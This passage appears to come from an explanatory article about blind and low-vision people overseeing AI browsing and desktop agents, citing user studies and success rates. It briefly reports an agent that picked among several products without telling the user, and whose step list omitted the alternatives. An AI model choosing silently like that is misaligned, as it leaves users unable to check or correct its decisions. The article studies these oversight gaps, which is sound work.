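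*Morae* (2025) reports another small study, in which four blind or low-vision people used browsing agents for a week. Here too, an agent made a choice without telling the user. When asked to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a basket at Target, it picked one of several available products without asking. Users could read a numbered list of the agent's reasoning and steps, but such a list helps with a choice only if it mentions the alternatives.

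Blind users also have many failures to catch. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people spent three weeks using an agent designed to work with screen readers. It operated desktop applications, so the results don't apply directly to web pages. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, succeeding on 52.5% of 1,258 commands. Some failures involved stopping at the wrong point, which a user may not notice if the only sign is on the screen.

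With a text-based agent, a screen-reader user could in principle check the same accessibility tree the model received. That would let them catch some errors that a sighted supervisor would miss, such as a total that omits the off-screen $6 delivery charge. But a misleading button label would fool both the user and the agent. With a screenshot-based agent, a blind supervisor needs someone or something to describe the images. If the model that misread the page also writes the description, it may repeat the mistake.
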